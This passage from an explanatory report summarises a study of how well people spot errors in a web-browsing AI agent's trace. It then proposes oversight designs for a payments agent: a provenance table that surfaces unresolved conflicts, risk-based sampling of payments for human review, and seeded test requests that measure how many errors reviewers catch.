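In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors by reading an agent's trace, its record of what it did and why. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and displayed its steps, explanations and screenshots.

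In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised a wrong answer from the agent 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows the agent's steps, and an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price.

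The researchers then built an interface around the checklist, with links from each item to the evidence, and tested it against the original display. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed, since some of the marks were wrong.

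Each study had only 12 people, so all of these effects are uncertain. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, and checklists written by an agent might be worse. Still, the results suggest that a clearer display can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

### What the agent should show

Participants particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. Marchal and colleagues argue more generally that people should be able to test a trustworthy agent's claims, with provenance systems to help them. For a payment, the reviewer needs the source and age of every fact that could change the decision, any conflicts between sources, and a list of what nobody checked. The payments agent's request for Friday's invoice might look like this:

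| Question | Finding | Source and age | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account should receive the money? | **Conflict:** the email and the supplier record give different numbers | Email of 6 October; record last confirmed six years ago | **Nobody has called the supplier** |
| Has anyone warned of fraud? | No warning found | Letters and emails since 2023 | **Telephone calls not covered** |
| Does the company owe €40,000? | Yes | Order of 2 September; delivery note of 21 September | Software compared quantities and prices |
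| Has the company already paid? | No payment found | Payments database, searched today | Search covered all years |

Unresolved questions come first, so the reviewer can see within seconds that somebody has to call the supplier. Each source should link to the exact sentence or database row, because a link to a 40-page document makes the reviewer repeat the search. The full trace should be available but not on the first screen.

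The company's software should fill in the last two columns wherever it can, because it has records of when the agent ran a search and whether a clerk logged a call, and it won't write "confirmed" just because an email used the word. Anything supported only by the model's output should appear as a claim, without a check mark.

### Using reviewers' time well

Participants in the last study took just under four minutes to judge one task. At that rate, a company that makes 200 payments a day would need about 13 hours of review every day. Reviewers in a hurry would start approving requests without reading them, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire reviewers and give attackers a chance to deceive them.

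The company can use the cost calculation to help decide which payments a person should see. It could send reviewers every payment to a new or changed account and every payment above a set amount, plus a random sample of the rest. If that comes to 15 payments a day, reviewing them takes about an hour. The random sample can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to write a rule for.

The company should also measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It can occasionally insert a test request with a known mistake, such as a conflict between two account numbers, and have the software block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers catch 65% of these mistakes, the company can use 65% as c when it works out what a review is worth.

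That figure applies only to mistakes a reviewer can see. If the number in the supplier record came from the forged email and the software no longer shows where it came from, a careful reviewer who opens both the record and the email will find nothing wrong, and only the call to the supplier can reveal the fraud.
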